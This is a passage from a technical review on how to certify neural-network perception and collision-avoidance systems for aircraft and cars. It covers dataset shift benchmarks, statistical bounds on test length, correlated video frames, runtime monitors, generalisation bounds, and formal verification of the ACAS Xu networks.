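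When Engstrom and colleagues showed each image to 40 workers, the average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the new ones. After correcting for this difference, they could not explain 3.6 (±1.5) points of the 11.7-point drop in accuracy. The correction makes the networks look better, but it doesn't make the original accuracy a safer guide to performance in service. ImageNet's creators kept only photographs that a convincing majority of workers recognised, whereas a camera on a landing aircraft also records frames that people would find unclear.

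The experiment included one CIFAR-10 network trained to withstand small pixel changes. Its accuracy on the new images was almost exactly what the formula for the other networks predicted. Although one network is weak evidence, this result gives no sign that robustness to such changes helps with ordinary new photographs.

### Damaged images, unusual views and wrong labels

Adding the damage artificially is an easier way to test a network on poor images. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, made ImageNet-C by applying 15 types of damage, including blur, noise, snow and fog, to ImageNet's test images at five strengths. They wanted to show which networks are preferable in safety-critical applications.

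Hendrycks and Dietterich found almost no change in relative robustness between AlexNet and the later ResNet networks. Relative robustness is measured by how much accuracy a network loses when the images get worse. For example, if one network's error rate rises from 40% to 70% and another's from 25% to 55%, the second is better in both conditions, but both have lost 30 points. They also found that a defence against pixel attacks gave substantial protection against common damage, even though attackers had already learned to get around it. So training against small pixel changes can help with some kinds of damage, although it doesn't guarantee that a network will withstand them.

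ImageNet-C is closer to the problems of driving and flight than a pixel radius is, but its fog is still artificial. Real fog hides the far end of a runway more than the near end, and web photographs don't include the distances needed to simulate this. *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) quotes the opposite objection, that such benchmarks often underestimate robustness. They give the network no chance to adapt to the corruption, whereas a camera in a fog bank records thousands of similar frames that a network could adapt to. Such adaptation would be of little use to an assessor who relies on the network staying fixed once it enters service, as Delseny and colleagues assume.

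For *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) changed the scene instead of the image file. They paid people to photograph household objects in their own homes. A phone app randomly assigned each photograph one of four rooms, one of 50 object rotations and one of three camera viewpoints. Of 95,824 photographs, 50,000 passed the checks. These cover 313 classes, 113 of which are also in ImageNet.

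Networks trained on ImageNet scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower on ObjectNet than on ImageNet, counting only the classes the two datasets share. ObjectNet's photographs were easier in some respects, since most objects were in the centre and in full view. For ResNet-152, accuracy differed by about 15 points between the best and worst rooms, 20 between the best and worst rotations, and 15 between the best and worst viewpoints. When only photographs taken in favourable conditions were used, accuracy mostly returned to its usual level. Seven people who took a preliminary test got about 95% right. Barbu and colleagues concluded that the results made safety-critical uses of object detection "suspect".

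Training on ObjectNet images gave ResNet-152 only a limited improvement. It classified 29% of ObjectNet images correctly without further training, 39% after the researchers retrained its last layer on eight ObjectNet images per class, and 50% after they used 64 per class.

ObjectNet covers nearly all rotations, but not in proportion to how often each occurs, so its scores are not failure rates. For example, a runway never appears upside down to a landing aircraft, and a runway detector's operational design domain (ODD) would exclude that view. *A reanalysis and correction to ObjectNet* (2020) points out that the dataset has biases of its own, since it contains only indoor objects that people can easily move.

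Test labels can also be wrong. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), Northcutt and colleagues examined the test sets of ten popular datasets. A program flagged labels that were probably wrong, and people checked them. On average, at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong. Removing or correcting them didn't change the ranking of the networks, so the errors did little harm to comparisons. But if 3.3% of labels are wrong, a perfect network scores 96.7%, and testers can't use such a set to confirm an error rate of one in a thousand. Even with correct labels, they would need enough test images to support such a claim.

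### What large pre-trained models have changed

The networks in these experiments date from 2018 or earlier. Developers now usually start from large models that other groups have trained on web images. *Perception Encoder* (2025) describes one such model, whose image network has 1.9 billion parameters and was trained on 5.4 billion pairs of images and text. The model classifies an image by finding the class name that fits best, without training on ImageNet's examples.

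The model scores 85.4% on ImageNet and 80.2% on the rebuilt test set, a drop of 5.2 points, which is about half of PNASNet's 10.7. On ObjectNet it scores 79.0% across all 313 classes and 88.2% on the classes shared with ImageNet, where ResNet-152 scored 29%. The large drop that Barbu and colleagues found in 2019 has essentially disappeared for the best models, so it is no longer a current limit.

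Smaller models have not caught up as much. A version of the same model with 0.09 billion parameters scores 78.4% on ImageNet and 71.9% on the shared ObjectNet classes. This matters if a vehicle's computer can't run the largest version fast enough.

ImageNet scores have also become a weaker guide to performance elsewhere. *DINOv3* (2025) compares models on a version of ImageNet with revised labels. Its large model beats the previous generation's model of the same size by half a point on this test set (90.2% to 89.7%), but by about ten points on ObjectNet (74.8% to 64.7%). The order can also reverse. A large ConvNeXt network trained with ImageNet labels beat its DINOv3 counterpart on the revised ImageNet by 89.6% to 88.9%, but lost on ObjectNet by 55.0% to 59.3%. When the testers doubled the width and height of the input images, the ConvNeXt network lost another 7.3 points on ObjectNet, while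 the DINOv3 version gained 5.9. A new camera could change the resolution in a similar way.

In February 2026, *Xray-Visual Models* reported a record 89.3% accuracy on ImageNet for models in which researchers train only a final layer. Because so many of the test set's labels are doubtful, there is little room left for improvement.

The new models are also harder to assess because their training data may include the test images. ImageNet's rebuilt test set and ObjectNet have been public since 2019, and nobody can check 5.4 billion web images for copies by hand. Barbu and colleagues foresaw this and put a one-pixel red border around every ObjectNet image so that others could recognise copies. Their rules also forbid training on the images. For an aircraft or a car, it is safer to test on recordings made after the model was finished.

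### A digit beside a camera frame

Better scores on web photographs do not make the photographs more representative of landing or driving. The table compares an MNIST digit with a frame from a vehicle's camera. The object sizes assume an image 1,920 pixels wide, a 60-degree field of view and a runway 45 metres wide.

| | MNIST digit | Driving or landing frame |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution | 28 × 28 grey pixels | About two million colour pixels |
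| Object size | Fills most of the image | Runway about 13 pixels wide at three nautical miles, pedestrian about 28 pixels tall at 100 metres |
| Number of objects | Always one | From none to dozens, some partly hidden |
| Time sequence | None | Many frames per second, each similar to the last |
| Sensors | One scanned image | Camera, often with radar, lidar, satellite positioning or motion sensors |
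| Cost of errors | The same for every error | Missing a pedestrian is usually worse than braking for a shadow |
| Stated ODD | None | Places, weather, light, speed and angles of approach |
| Inputs outside every class | None in the test set | Debris, animals, a runway closed for repairs |

Despite its size, ImageNet differs from perception tasks in aircraft and cars in most of the same ways as MNIST. The usual version, with 1,000 classes, has about 20 times as many training images as MNIST, and they are much larger and more varied. This reduces the difference in resolution but doesn't remove it. The standard test still expects one label per photograph, with no time sequence or second sensor, and it counts confusing two breeds of dog as heavily as any other mistake. Every test image belongs to one of the 1,000 classes, and the dataset has no ODD.

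A larger dataset would help more if its images came from cameras like those on the aircraft or car. Enough frames from real landing approaches would have the right resolution and show small and partly hidden runways, as well as scenes with several objects or none. They would also include some inputs that belong to no class, but never all of them, since the system may meet an object that nobody has recorded. Images from the right kind of vehicle can still come from the wrong places, and networks trained on one driving dataset often lose accuracy on another.

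Time sequences and additional sensors require a different kind of recording. A million separate photographs don't show whether a detector loses a pedestrian for one frame or for thirty in a row. At 30 frames per second, a car travelling at 100 kilometres per hour covers less than a metre during one missed frame and about 28 metres during thirty. A detector that misses single frames scattered over many journeys could have the same accuracy per frame as one that misses thirty in a row.

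People have to decide how serious each kind of error is and what the operational design domain (ODD) covers, because no amount of data will settle either. Suppose two detectors each make ten errors in 1,000 frames. One misses ten pedestrians, and the other reports ten pedestrians who aren't there. Both are 99% accurate, and an engineer can't work out from the images how many false alarms are worth accepting to avoid one missed pedestrian. Engineers also have to define the ODD before they collect data, because otherwise they can't know which conditions the dataset is missing. For ACAS Xu, they can at least write the limits as ranges for its five inputs.

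Recorded data, however extensive, also don't show how a network's output affects its later inputs. If a runway detector places the runway too far to the left, the aircraft turns left, and the next frame shows a view that isn't in the recording. Engineers call this a closed loop. Testing it requires a simulator or a real vehicle, because the next frame in a recording is the same whatever the network's output.

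## Statistics: how much test data a safety claim needs

Even if a team's recordings matched a runway detector's conditions of use exactly and every label were correct, the team would still need enough recordings, because a detector that fails rarely can have no failures in a short test. The required test length depends mostly on how rare failures must be.

### The zero-failure bound

Let p be the probability that a model fails on one trial, such as one image. If the trials are independent, the model passes n of them in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers who see a perfect score can rule out every value of p that would have made such a score less than 5% likely. The highest value they can't rule out is the solution of (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which is

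p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 is −ln 0.05, or 2.996, rounded up. The result is the 95% upper limit on the failure rate, because a model with a higher rate has less than a 5% chance of passing.

A perfect score on MNIST's 10,000 test images therefore supports only the claim that the error rate is below about 3 in 10,000. A camera that records 30 frames per second produces 108,000 images an hour, so that rate would allow about 32 errors an hour. With 30 errors in 10,000, roughly the level Xiao cites for good networks, the upper limit on the error rate is about 0.4%, or more than 400 errors an hour. These figures would apply only to a camera that filmed digits like those in MNIST.

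The same formula gives the number of failure-free flight hours needed to support each of the FAA's targets.

| Effect of the failure | Acceptable probability per flight hour | Failure-free hours needed | Time for one aircraft flying non-stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 4 months |
| Major | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 34 years |
| Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 3,400 years |
| Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 342,000 years |

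*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) defends the strictness of the last target. If a critical system fails at a rate of one in a billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft with a working life of 30 years has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems. These figures imply that the fleet flies about 100 million hours in total. Testing to show that the system meets the target would take thirty times as long.

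### Miles without a death

Driverless cars are usually compared with human drivers. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the research organisation RAND, started from the 2013 US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

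That figure is a minimum. A driverless car exactly as safe as a human driver has only a 5% chance of passing the test. One twice as safe has a 22% chance, and one ten times as safe has a 74% chance. Kalra and Paddock therefore calculated how far the cars would have to drive if some failures occurred.

| What the test should show, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
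|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than this, given no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| The cars are safer than humans, if they are in fact 20% safer | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Estimating the rate to within 20% requires observing about 96 deaths, because the relative error shrinks with the square root of the number of events: (1.96/0.2)² ≈ 96. The figure in the last row gives the test an 80% chance of detecting the improvement.

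Bishop (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle Reliability?*, replied that crashes might be the more practical measure, since seat belts and airbags stop many crashes from becoming fatal and driverless cars will still have them. Counting crashes makes the test far shorter, but the result is weak evidence about deaths unless driverless cars crash in much the same ways as people. A car that avoided most parking bumps but sometimes hit a stationary lorry at full speed could have fewer crashes than human drivers and more deaths. The human crash rate is also uncertain, because many crashes go unreported. Kalra and Paddock give 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, but an estimated 382 when unreported ones are included.

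A larger fleet also shortens the wait. Kalra (2016), in *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, notes that 10,000 cars could cover the 275 million miles in about six weeks. But a company that puts 10,000 cars on the road has effectively deployed them already, so the evidence comes too late to inform the decision to release them.

### The case against testing ordinary software this way

Ordinary software raises the same difficulties. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a flight system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Such a system would run for an average of about ten billion hours before failing. Testing until the first failure would take over a million years with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once. To meet this failure rate while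 handling ten inputs a second, the software must fail on no more than about one input in 360 trillion.

Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, also asked whether developers could reach the target by fixing bugs and extrapolating the improvement. In one program from an earlier experiment, the share of inputs that caused a failure fell from 98% after the first fix to less than 0.1% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the developers would have to remove 23 bugs, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

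Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows down because frequent faults show up early, leaving those that testing rarely triggers. They cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. They also warn that a bad fix can make a program worse by any amount, so confidence returns only after another long run without failures. This is a particular problem for a neural network, because retraining it on a few difficult images can change all its weights, which makes earlier test results weak evidence about the new version.

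Both papers conclude that testing can't confirm the reliability that aviation requires. Littlewood and Strigini add that even a team that achieved it would not know until the product had been in use for a very long time. They are also uneasy that the authorities judge software by how it was developed and set no numerical target for its errors. They argue that if the one-in-a-billion target comes from an analysis of risk, it should cover design faults as well as worn-out parts. A learned runway detector has no low-level requirements to trace, so the authorities also lose much of the evidence they would use instead.

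### Correlated frames

The zero-failure bound applies to independent trials, and successive video frames are not independent. Suppose a team films 200 landing approaches of three minutes each at 30 frames per second. A detector that finds the runway in all 1.08 million frames appears to miss at most three in a million. But the frames from one approach have the same runway, weather and camera. If these conditions determine whether the detector works, the team has run only 200 independent trials and can claim that the detector fails on at most 1.5% of approaches.

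The effective sample size probably lies between the number of approaches and the number of frames. A rule from survey statistics divides the number of frames by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of frames per approach and ρ is the correlation between errors on frames from the same approach. With m = 5,400 and ρ = 0.1, the 1.08 million frames are equivalent to about 2,000 independent ones. The rule is only a rough guide when failures are this rare, and a team that has seen no failures can't estimate ρ from its own test.

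Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024) discuss when errors cluster in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, a report from a project that EASA and Daedalean, a Swiss company developing flight software, completed in 2021. Some errors are isolated. Changing a single pixel might correct the answer, and the next frame is no more likely than usual to be wrong. But if the aircraft is in conditions that were scarce in the training data or that make the task harder, one error makes another more likely.

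The clustering of errors can matter more than the error rate. Suppose a detector misses 3 frames in 10,000, and only runs of three or more consecutive misses are dangerous. If the misses are independent, such a run occurs about once every 340,000 hours. If each miss has a 90% chance of being followed immediately by another, it occurs more than twice an hour, even though the error rate per frame is the same.

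Engineers therefore have to work out how the rest of the system would respond to an error on a frame before they can call it a hazard. Software that tracks the runway over time can bridge a short gap in detections, and a pilot may notice a long one. But a detector can stay within its two-pixel tolerance on every frame and still pull the aircraft to one side if all its small errors point the same way. Cima and colleagues note that most tracking methods rely on errors averaging out to zero, which a small average error does not guarantee.

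### Using a test set more than once

The bound also assumes that the developers chose the model without using the test results. A model that fails on 3 images in 10,000 has about a 5% chance of a perfect score on 10,000 images. If a team tests 20 such models and their results are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one will get a perfect score. The team could then present that model as meeting the limit, even though it got its perfect score by luck.

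If the team decides in advance to test k models, it can account for the multiple tests by dividing the 5% by k. The limit then becomes ln(k/0.05)/n, which is about 6/n for 20 models and 10/n for 1,000. The limit therefore rises slowly with the number of models, as long as the developers learn nothing else from the test.

In practice, developers look at the images their model got wrong and change the model to handle them. After a few rounds, the score may be perfect because the model handles those particular images, and the simple correction no longer applies. An independent tester can prevent this by keeping the images secret and reporting only whether each model passed. Cima and colleagues allow several models to be evaluated on one test set only under careful control, because otherwise the guarantees may not hold.

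Recht and colleagues found that years of reusing the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test sets had done little to distort scores. This finding is more reassuring for comparisons between networks with error rates of several percent than for a safety claim, where fixing three known failures may turn an unacceptable result into a perfect one.

### Test conditions in the wrong proportions

Even a fresh test set of independent images gives the wrong failure rate if its conditions are in the wrong proportions, as in the earlier low-sun example. Suppose a pedestrian detector misses 0.1% of pedestrians in clear daylight and 4% in rain at night, and that night rain makes up 5% of operation. The overall miss rate is

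0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 4% = 0.295%.

On a test set with 1% night rain, the expected rate is 0.99 × 0.1% + 0.01 × 4% = 0.139%, less than half as much. Adding more images in the same proportions would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error.

Reweighting the results by the true proportions corrects the estimate, but it also shows how little the testers know about the rare condition. If 1% of a set of 10,000 images show night rain, there are only 100 such images. If the detector misses the pedestrians in four of them, the 95% upper limit on the miss rate in night rain is about 9%. Putting that into the first formula gives an overall rate of about 0.54%, even with the daylight rate held at 0.1%. With 2,000 night-rain images and 80 misses, the upper limit for night rain would fall to about 4.8%, and the overall rate to about 0.34%. It is therefore useful to collect far more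 images of a difficult condition than its share of operation, and then reduce their weight in the overall estimate to match that share.

Reweighting can't correct for a condition that is missing from the test set. If snow makes up 0.1% of operation and the set has no snow, the miss rate in snow could be anything up to 100%. That could add as much as 0.1 percentage points to the overall miss rate, which is equal to the daylight rate.

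It is also hard to check whether the proportions are right. Cima and colleagues point out that a colour image of 512 by 512 pixels has 786,432 values, too many for most statistical comparisons. Engineers can instead compare simpler quantities, such as altitude, time of day, brightness and contrast. A mismatch between the test data and operation shows that the images aren't representative, but a match doesn't prove that they are, because they may differ in some way that nobody measured.

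### Redundancy and monitors

Engineers can reduce the amount of testing by requiring less reliability from the model and adding a separate monitor. Suppose the detector fails no more than once in 10,000 hours, and the monitor misses no more than one in 100,000 of those failures. Together they would meet the target of one undetected failure in a billion hours. Showing this would take about 30,000 failure-free hours for the detector and 300,000 staged failures for the monitor, a large but not impossible amount of testing.

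Littlewood and Strigini describe a similar policy in the British nuclear industry. Its guidelines did not let anyone assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, so plants also needed separate protection. About 30,000 independent demands without a failure would support that figure. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one useful case, though probably not in all. If so, developers who only follow a standard may miss opportunities to reduce risk.

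Rarely used systems are much easier to test. Butler and Finelli calculated that software with one input a day could reach their target in 1.3 years of testing, if each test took a tenth of a second. Testing can't be sped up in this way for a camera that delivers 30 frames a second.

Multiplying the failure rates of redundant systems is valid only if the systems fail independently. Butler and Finelli consider three programs that vote on each answer, each failing on one input in a million. If the failures are independent, at least two programs fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. Otherwise, the rate could be far higher, and measuring it directly would require the same impossible amount of testing. They also describe programs that each fail once in 10,000 hours but fail together once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing would most likely reveal no joint failure, and a team that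 then assumed independence would underestimate the risk by a factor of several hundred.

Butler and Finelli report that John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found many more joint failures than independence would predict. According to Littlewood and Strigini, one reason is that some inputs are difficult for every version. The effect can be large. In the pedestrian example, suppose two detectors have the miss rates given above, and their misses are independent within each condition. Multiplying the overall rates gives 0.00295², or about 9 joint misses per million pedestrians. The correct figure is 0.95 × 0.001² + 0.05 × 0.04², or about 81 per million, and nearly all of them occur in night rain.

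A monitor that works differently from the detector should share fewer weaknesses with it. Cima and colleagues discuss an experimental taxiing system in which a network follows the centreline. The monitor can stop the aircraft if satellite and motion sensors show it too far off course, if a conventional vision program gives a different result from the network, or if the images look unlike the training data.

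Cima and colleagues accept such designs where they work, but not as a general substitute for evidence about the network. Stopping may be dangerous on a runway or a motorway, and an aircraft in flight can't stop at all. For a task such as spotting other aircraft, a monitor that could recognise every mistake might have to be as complex as the detector. Even a perfect monitor would only detect the network's failures, which isn't enough if the network fails often.

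### Evidence from before the test

Engineers rarely know nothing about a system before they test it, and Bayesian statistics lets them combine earlier evidence with the results. Littlewood and Strigini give the probability that a system will run for another t hours after t₀ hours without a failure as

((b + t₀) / (b + t₀ + t))ᵃ,

where a and b describe the engineer's earlier belief about the failure rate. For an engineer with no earlier knowledge, their formula reduces to t₀/(t₀ + t). After 1,000 hours without a failure, there is an even chance that the system will fail within the next 1,000.

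When a = 1, the earlier belief has the same effect as b extra hours of failure-free running. If a team can test for only 1,000 hours and wants an even chance of a million more hours without a failure, its earlier evidence must be equivalent to 999,000 failure-free hours. The formula shows exactly how much the claim depends on that evidence, but someone still has to justify the evidence.

A developer's past successes give only limited support to a safety claim about a new product. If n earlier products all met their target, and nothing else is known, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that the next one will do so at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes this is 11/12, so the new product has about an 8% chance of falling short. They add that there is no accepted measure of how similar two software products are. Similarity is even harder to judge for learned models, because a new camera or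 dataset can change which images a network gets wrong.

### Simulating rare events

Kalra and Paddock list simulation among the ways to supplement road tests. Its main statistical advantage is that engineers can skip the uneventful miles. Suppose a dangerous situation, such as a child running out from behind a bus, arises once in ten million miles, and the car must not hit a child this way more than once in a billion miles. It must then avoid a collision in at least 99% of these situations. By the zero-failure bound, 300 independent simulated runs without a collision would support that claim, whereas road testing would take three billion miles without such a collision.

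The saving depends on knowing how often the situation arises, which engineers must estimate from real traffic data. If it arises ten times as often as they thought, there will be ten times as many collisions. The 300 runs must also vary as real cases do, in the child's speed and clothing, the light and the road surface. Simulated images may be easier or harder for a network than real ones, so Cima and colleagues would use such results only where engineers understand the difference well. The calculation also covers only situations that someone has thought to simulate. Kalra and Paddock doubt that even these methods can establish safety before cars go on sale.

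### Generalisation bounds

A generalisation bound is a mathematical limit on how much worse a model can do on new data than on the data used to develop it. EASA and Daedalean's first joint report, *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks* (2020), examined whether such bounds could provide performance guarantees. They are attractive because developers could use their training images as evidence, and they usually have many more of those than test images.

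In a simple version, training selects one network from N possible ones, using n independent images. With 95% confidence,

true error rate ≤ training error rate + √((ln N + 3) / 2n).

The term ln N accounts for the chance that the chosen network fits the training images by luck, as one of 20 tested models might. It is very large for neural networks. The MNIST network with 166,406 parameters mentioned earlier, stored at 32 bits each, is one of 2^5,324,992 possible networks, so ln N is about 3.7 million. With MNIST's 60,000 training images, the last term of the formula comes to about 5.5. This puts the upper limit on the error rate at about 550%, which is uninformative because an error rate cannot exceed 100%. Reducing the last term to one percentage point would take about 18 billion training images.

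*Tightening the Evaluation of PAC Bounds Using Formal Verification Results* (2024) describes a better way to measure complexity, the PAC-Bayes approach, which treats the network as a random draw from a distribution of networks. The complexity penalty then depends on how far training moves that distribution from one chosen beforehand, rather than on the number of possible networks. This approach produced the first non-vacuous bounds for neural networks, meaning that the bound on the error rate was below 100%. These bounds were a theoretical advance, but they are still far too loose to demonstrate a rate of one failure in a billion hours.

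EASA's *MLEAP Final Report* (2024), written by Airbus Protect and two partners, reviews the available methods and warns that some measures based on the size of a network's weights get worse as the network's performance on new data improves. A developer who used one of these measures to choose between networks could pick the worse one.

Generalisation bounds also share the main assumptions of ordinary testing. The images must be independent and come from the conditions of use, and the guarantee covers only the average over those conditions, so the miss rate in night rain could still be high. The bounds also still require large amounts of data. For a network that makes no training errors, the simple version tightens to (ln N + 3)/n. In the best case, where the developers fixed the network before seeing any data, N is 1 and the limit is 3/n, the same as the zero-failure bound.

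## Formal verification: ACAS Xu as the aviation benchmark

Formal verification could replace billions of hours of testing, because one proof covers every input in a region and requires no test data. Aviation authorities already accept proofs about conventional software. DO-333, a supplement to DO-178C, explains how developers can use formal analysis in place of some tests. Much of the research on formally verifying neural networks has used a single aviation example, the collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu.

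### A table too large for the aircraft

Airliners carry TCAS II, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. ACAS X is the family of systems meant to succeed it, and ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft, can also advise left or right turns.

The designers of ACAS Xu used a computer to derive its turning rules instead of writing them by hand. They modeled an encounter as a Markov decision process, in which the situation changes from moment to moment, partly by chance and partly because of what the aircraft does. The model assigns a very large penalty to a collision and a small one to an unnecessary turn. The computer calculated the expected penalty for each possible advisory in each situation on a grid and stored the results in a table. In flight, the system looks up the current situation and issues the advisory with the lowest expected penalty.

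Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, put the raw output of the calculation at hundreds of gigabytes. Engineers reduced the table for horizontal advisories by a factor of about 180, but it still takes up over two gigabytes, more than the 512 megabytes of memory in a recent flight management computer.

In *Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2016), Julian, Lopez and colleagues trained a neural network to reproduce the table, which cut the storage needed by a factor of about 1,000. Small errors in the costs matter little as long as the best advisory stays the same, so their loss function penalised errors more heavily when those errors could change the best advisory.

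This line of work produced the 45 networks that researchers now use as a benchmark. There is one network for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until the two aircraft reach the same altitude. Each network has five inputs.

| Input | Meaning | Range |
|---|---|---|
| ρ | Distance to the other aircraft (the intruder) | 0 to 60,760 feet |
| θ | Direction of the intruder, relative to the aircraft's own heading | −π to π radians |
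| ψ | Heading of the intruder, relative to the aircraft's own heading | −π to π radians |
| v_own | The aircraft's own speed | 100 to 1,200 feet per second |
| v_int | The intruder's speed | 0 to 1,200 feet per second |

Each network has 300 neurons in six layers of 50, with about 13,000 adjustable weights. It computes a score for each of five advisories: clear of conflict (no turn needed), weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

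The benchmark pairs these networks with ten properties that they ought to have, and it includes no recorded encounters.

### Two of the ten properties

Each property has a condition on the inputs and a requirement for the scores. Property 1 concerns an intruder that is far away and much slower than the aircraft. In that situation, the score for "clear of conflict" must stay below a fixed limit:

if ρ ≥ 55,947.691, v_own ≥ 1,145 and v_int ≤ 60, then s_COC ≤ 1,500.

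Here s_COC is the score for "clear of conflict". The distance is a little over nine nautical miles.

Property 3 concerns an intruder that is close, straight ahead and flying towards the aircraft. The network must not advise "clear of conflict", so at least one other advisory must have a lower score:

if 1,500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1,800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v_own ≥ 980 and v_int ≥ 960, then s_i < s_COC for at least one other advisory i.

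An angle of 0.06 radians is about 3.4 degrees, and a relative heading of 3.10 radians is almost exactly opposite to the aircraft's own.

### Proving a property of two neurons

A verifier searches for a counterexample, an input that meets the condition but leads to scores that break the requirement. The property holds if the verifier shows that none exists.

Suppose a network has one input x, which can take any value from −1 to 1, and two neurons. Like those in ACAS Xu, each neuron computes a weighted sum and replaces any negative result with zero:

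a = max(0, x) and b = max(0, −x).

The network's score is s = a + b, and the property to prove is that s never exceeds 1.5.

The verifier can begin with the interval method used for image networks, which finds a range for each neuron. Both a and b lie between 0 and 1, so s lies between 0 and 2. This is inconclusive because 2 is above the limit. The bound is too high because it allows a and b to both be 1, which no value of x can cause.

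The verifier can then split the problem into two cases. If x is zero or more, then a = x and b = 0, so s = x, which is at most 1. If x is negative, then a = 0 and b = −x, so s is again at most 1. Neither case contains a counterexample, so the property holds. If the limit were 0.8, the verifier would find a counterexample in the first case, such as x = 0.9, and anyone could confirm it by running the network.

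Better bounds can make the split unnecessary. Between −1 and 1, the straight line (x + 1)/2 is never below max(0, x), and (1 − x)/2 is never below max(0, −x). Adding the two lines gives

s ≤ (x + 1)/2 + (1 − x)/2 = 1,

which proves the property in one step. The lines preserve the connection between a and b because both are written in terms of x.

With 300 neurons, there are 2³⁰⁰ combinations of cases, or about 10⁹⁰. Most of them can't occur, just as a and b can't both be positive in the example, but the number that remain can be very large. *UR4NNV* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes the resulting trade-off. Exact methods work through all the cases and always reach an answer, but they can take hours or days on a small network. Approximate methods are much faster, but when they fail to prove a property, they don't show whether the network violates it or the bounds are just too loose.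 The best tools combine the two approaches by calculating linear bounds and splitting only the cases that remain undecided.

### From days to seconds

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) introduced the ten properties in *Reluplex*, a paper named after their verifier. The verifier extends the simplex method, a standard way to solve systems of linear inequalities, to neural networks. It starts with values that may be wrong for some neurons and repairs them one at a time. It considers a neuron's two cases, active and inactive, separately only if the repairs keep failing.

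Katz and colleagues ran Reluplex on 171 combinations of a network and a property. The 2026 edition of VNN-COMP, the annual competition for verification tools, used 186, with properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks and properties 5 to 10 on one network each. The table compares the 2017 results with those of the best tools in 2026.

| Property | Reluplex: proved | Violated | Unfinished | Hours for finished runs | VNN-COMP 2026: proved | Violated |
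|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41 | 0 | 4 | 110 | 45 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 35 | 0 | 23 | 6 | 39 |
| 3 | 42 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 42 | 3 |
| 4 | 42 | 0 | 0 | 3.5 | 42 | 3 |
| 5 to 10 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 100 | 4 | 2 |

The finished runs took Reluplex about ten days in total. Property 6 alone took 50 hours.

Nearly all the violations in 2017 were of property 2. It has the same condition as property 1, a distant and slow intruder, and requires that "clear of conflict" never has the highest, and therefore worst, of the five scores. A violation means the network scores doing nothing as the worst option when the intruder is more than nine miles away, which would cause an unnecessary turn but not a collision. The other violation was of property 8, which applies when the aircraft are far apart in altitude and the previous advisory was weak left. The network should then either continue with weak left or advise "clear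 of conflict", but Reluplex found an input for which it did neither.

In 2026, with a time limit of 116 seconds per instance, three tools settled all 186 instances, according to Ladner and colleagues: α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and Vibecheck. Vibecheck's two developers had an AI coding assistant write it over two months. Vibecheck proved property 6 in 8.4 seconds. Reluplex had been unable to settle property 7, but α,β-CROWN found a counterexample in 0.37 seconds. Proving property 2 on a network for which it holds, one of the hardest instances, took the three tools between 13 and 18 seconds. Some of the improvement comes from hardware, since all three ran on machines with graphics processors.

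The new violations of properties 3 and 4 occur on three networks that Katz and colleagues had excluded when checking those properties. These networks apply when the aircraft will take longest to reach the same altitude, so "clear of conflict" may well be the right advice even if the intruder is horizontally close. If so, the properties are wrong for those networks, and retraining them to satisfy the properties would make the system worse.

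### Errors in the verifiers

Verifiers can give wrong answers. In 2017, Reluplex reported counterexamples to property 2 on 35 of the 36 networks tested. The 2026 tools proved the property on two of those 36, so at least one of the earlier counterexamples must have been false, probably because of rounding.

Most verification methods assume exact arithmetic, but computers round results. Before 2026, VNN-COMP accepted counterexamples that violated the stated conditions by a small tolerance, so two contradictory answers could both count as correct. Ladner and colleagues now require the input to meet the conditions exactly, and they rerun the network in one fixed software environment. An aircraft's computer might round differently from that environment, so a proof about the published network doesn't automatically apply to the code on board.

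Three of the 13 tools lost points on ACAS Xu for answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. Such errors matter more in certification than in a competition, because a false proof could hide a real fault. The organisers eventually want to require every tool to produce a proof that a separate program can check. An assessor would then need to trust only the checker, which can be much simpler than the verifier.

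### Why researchers settled on ACAS Xu

Katz and colleagues released both the networks and the properties, so other groups could run their own tools on the same problems and compare times. The problems were also about the right difficulty, since in 2017 most were solvable but slow, which left plenty of room for improvement.

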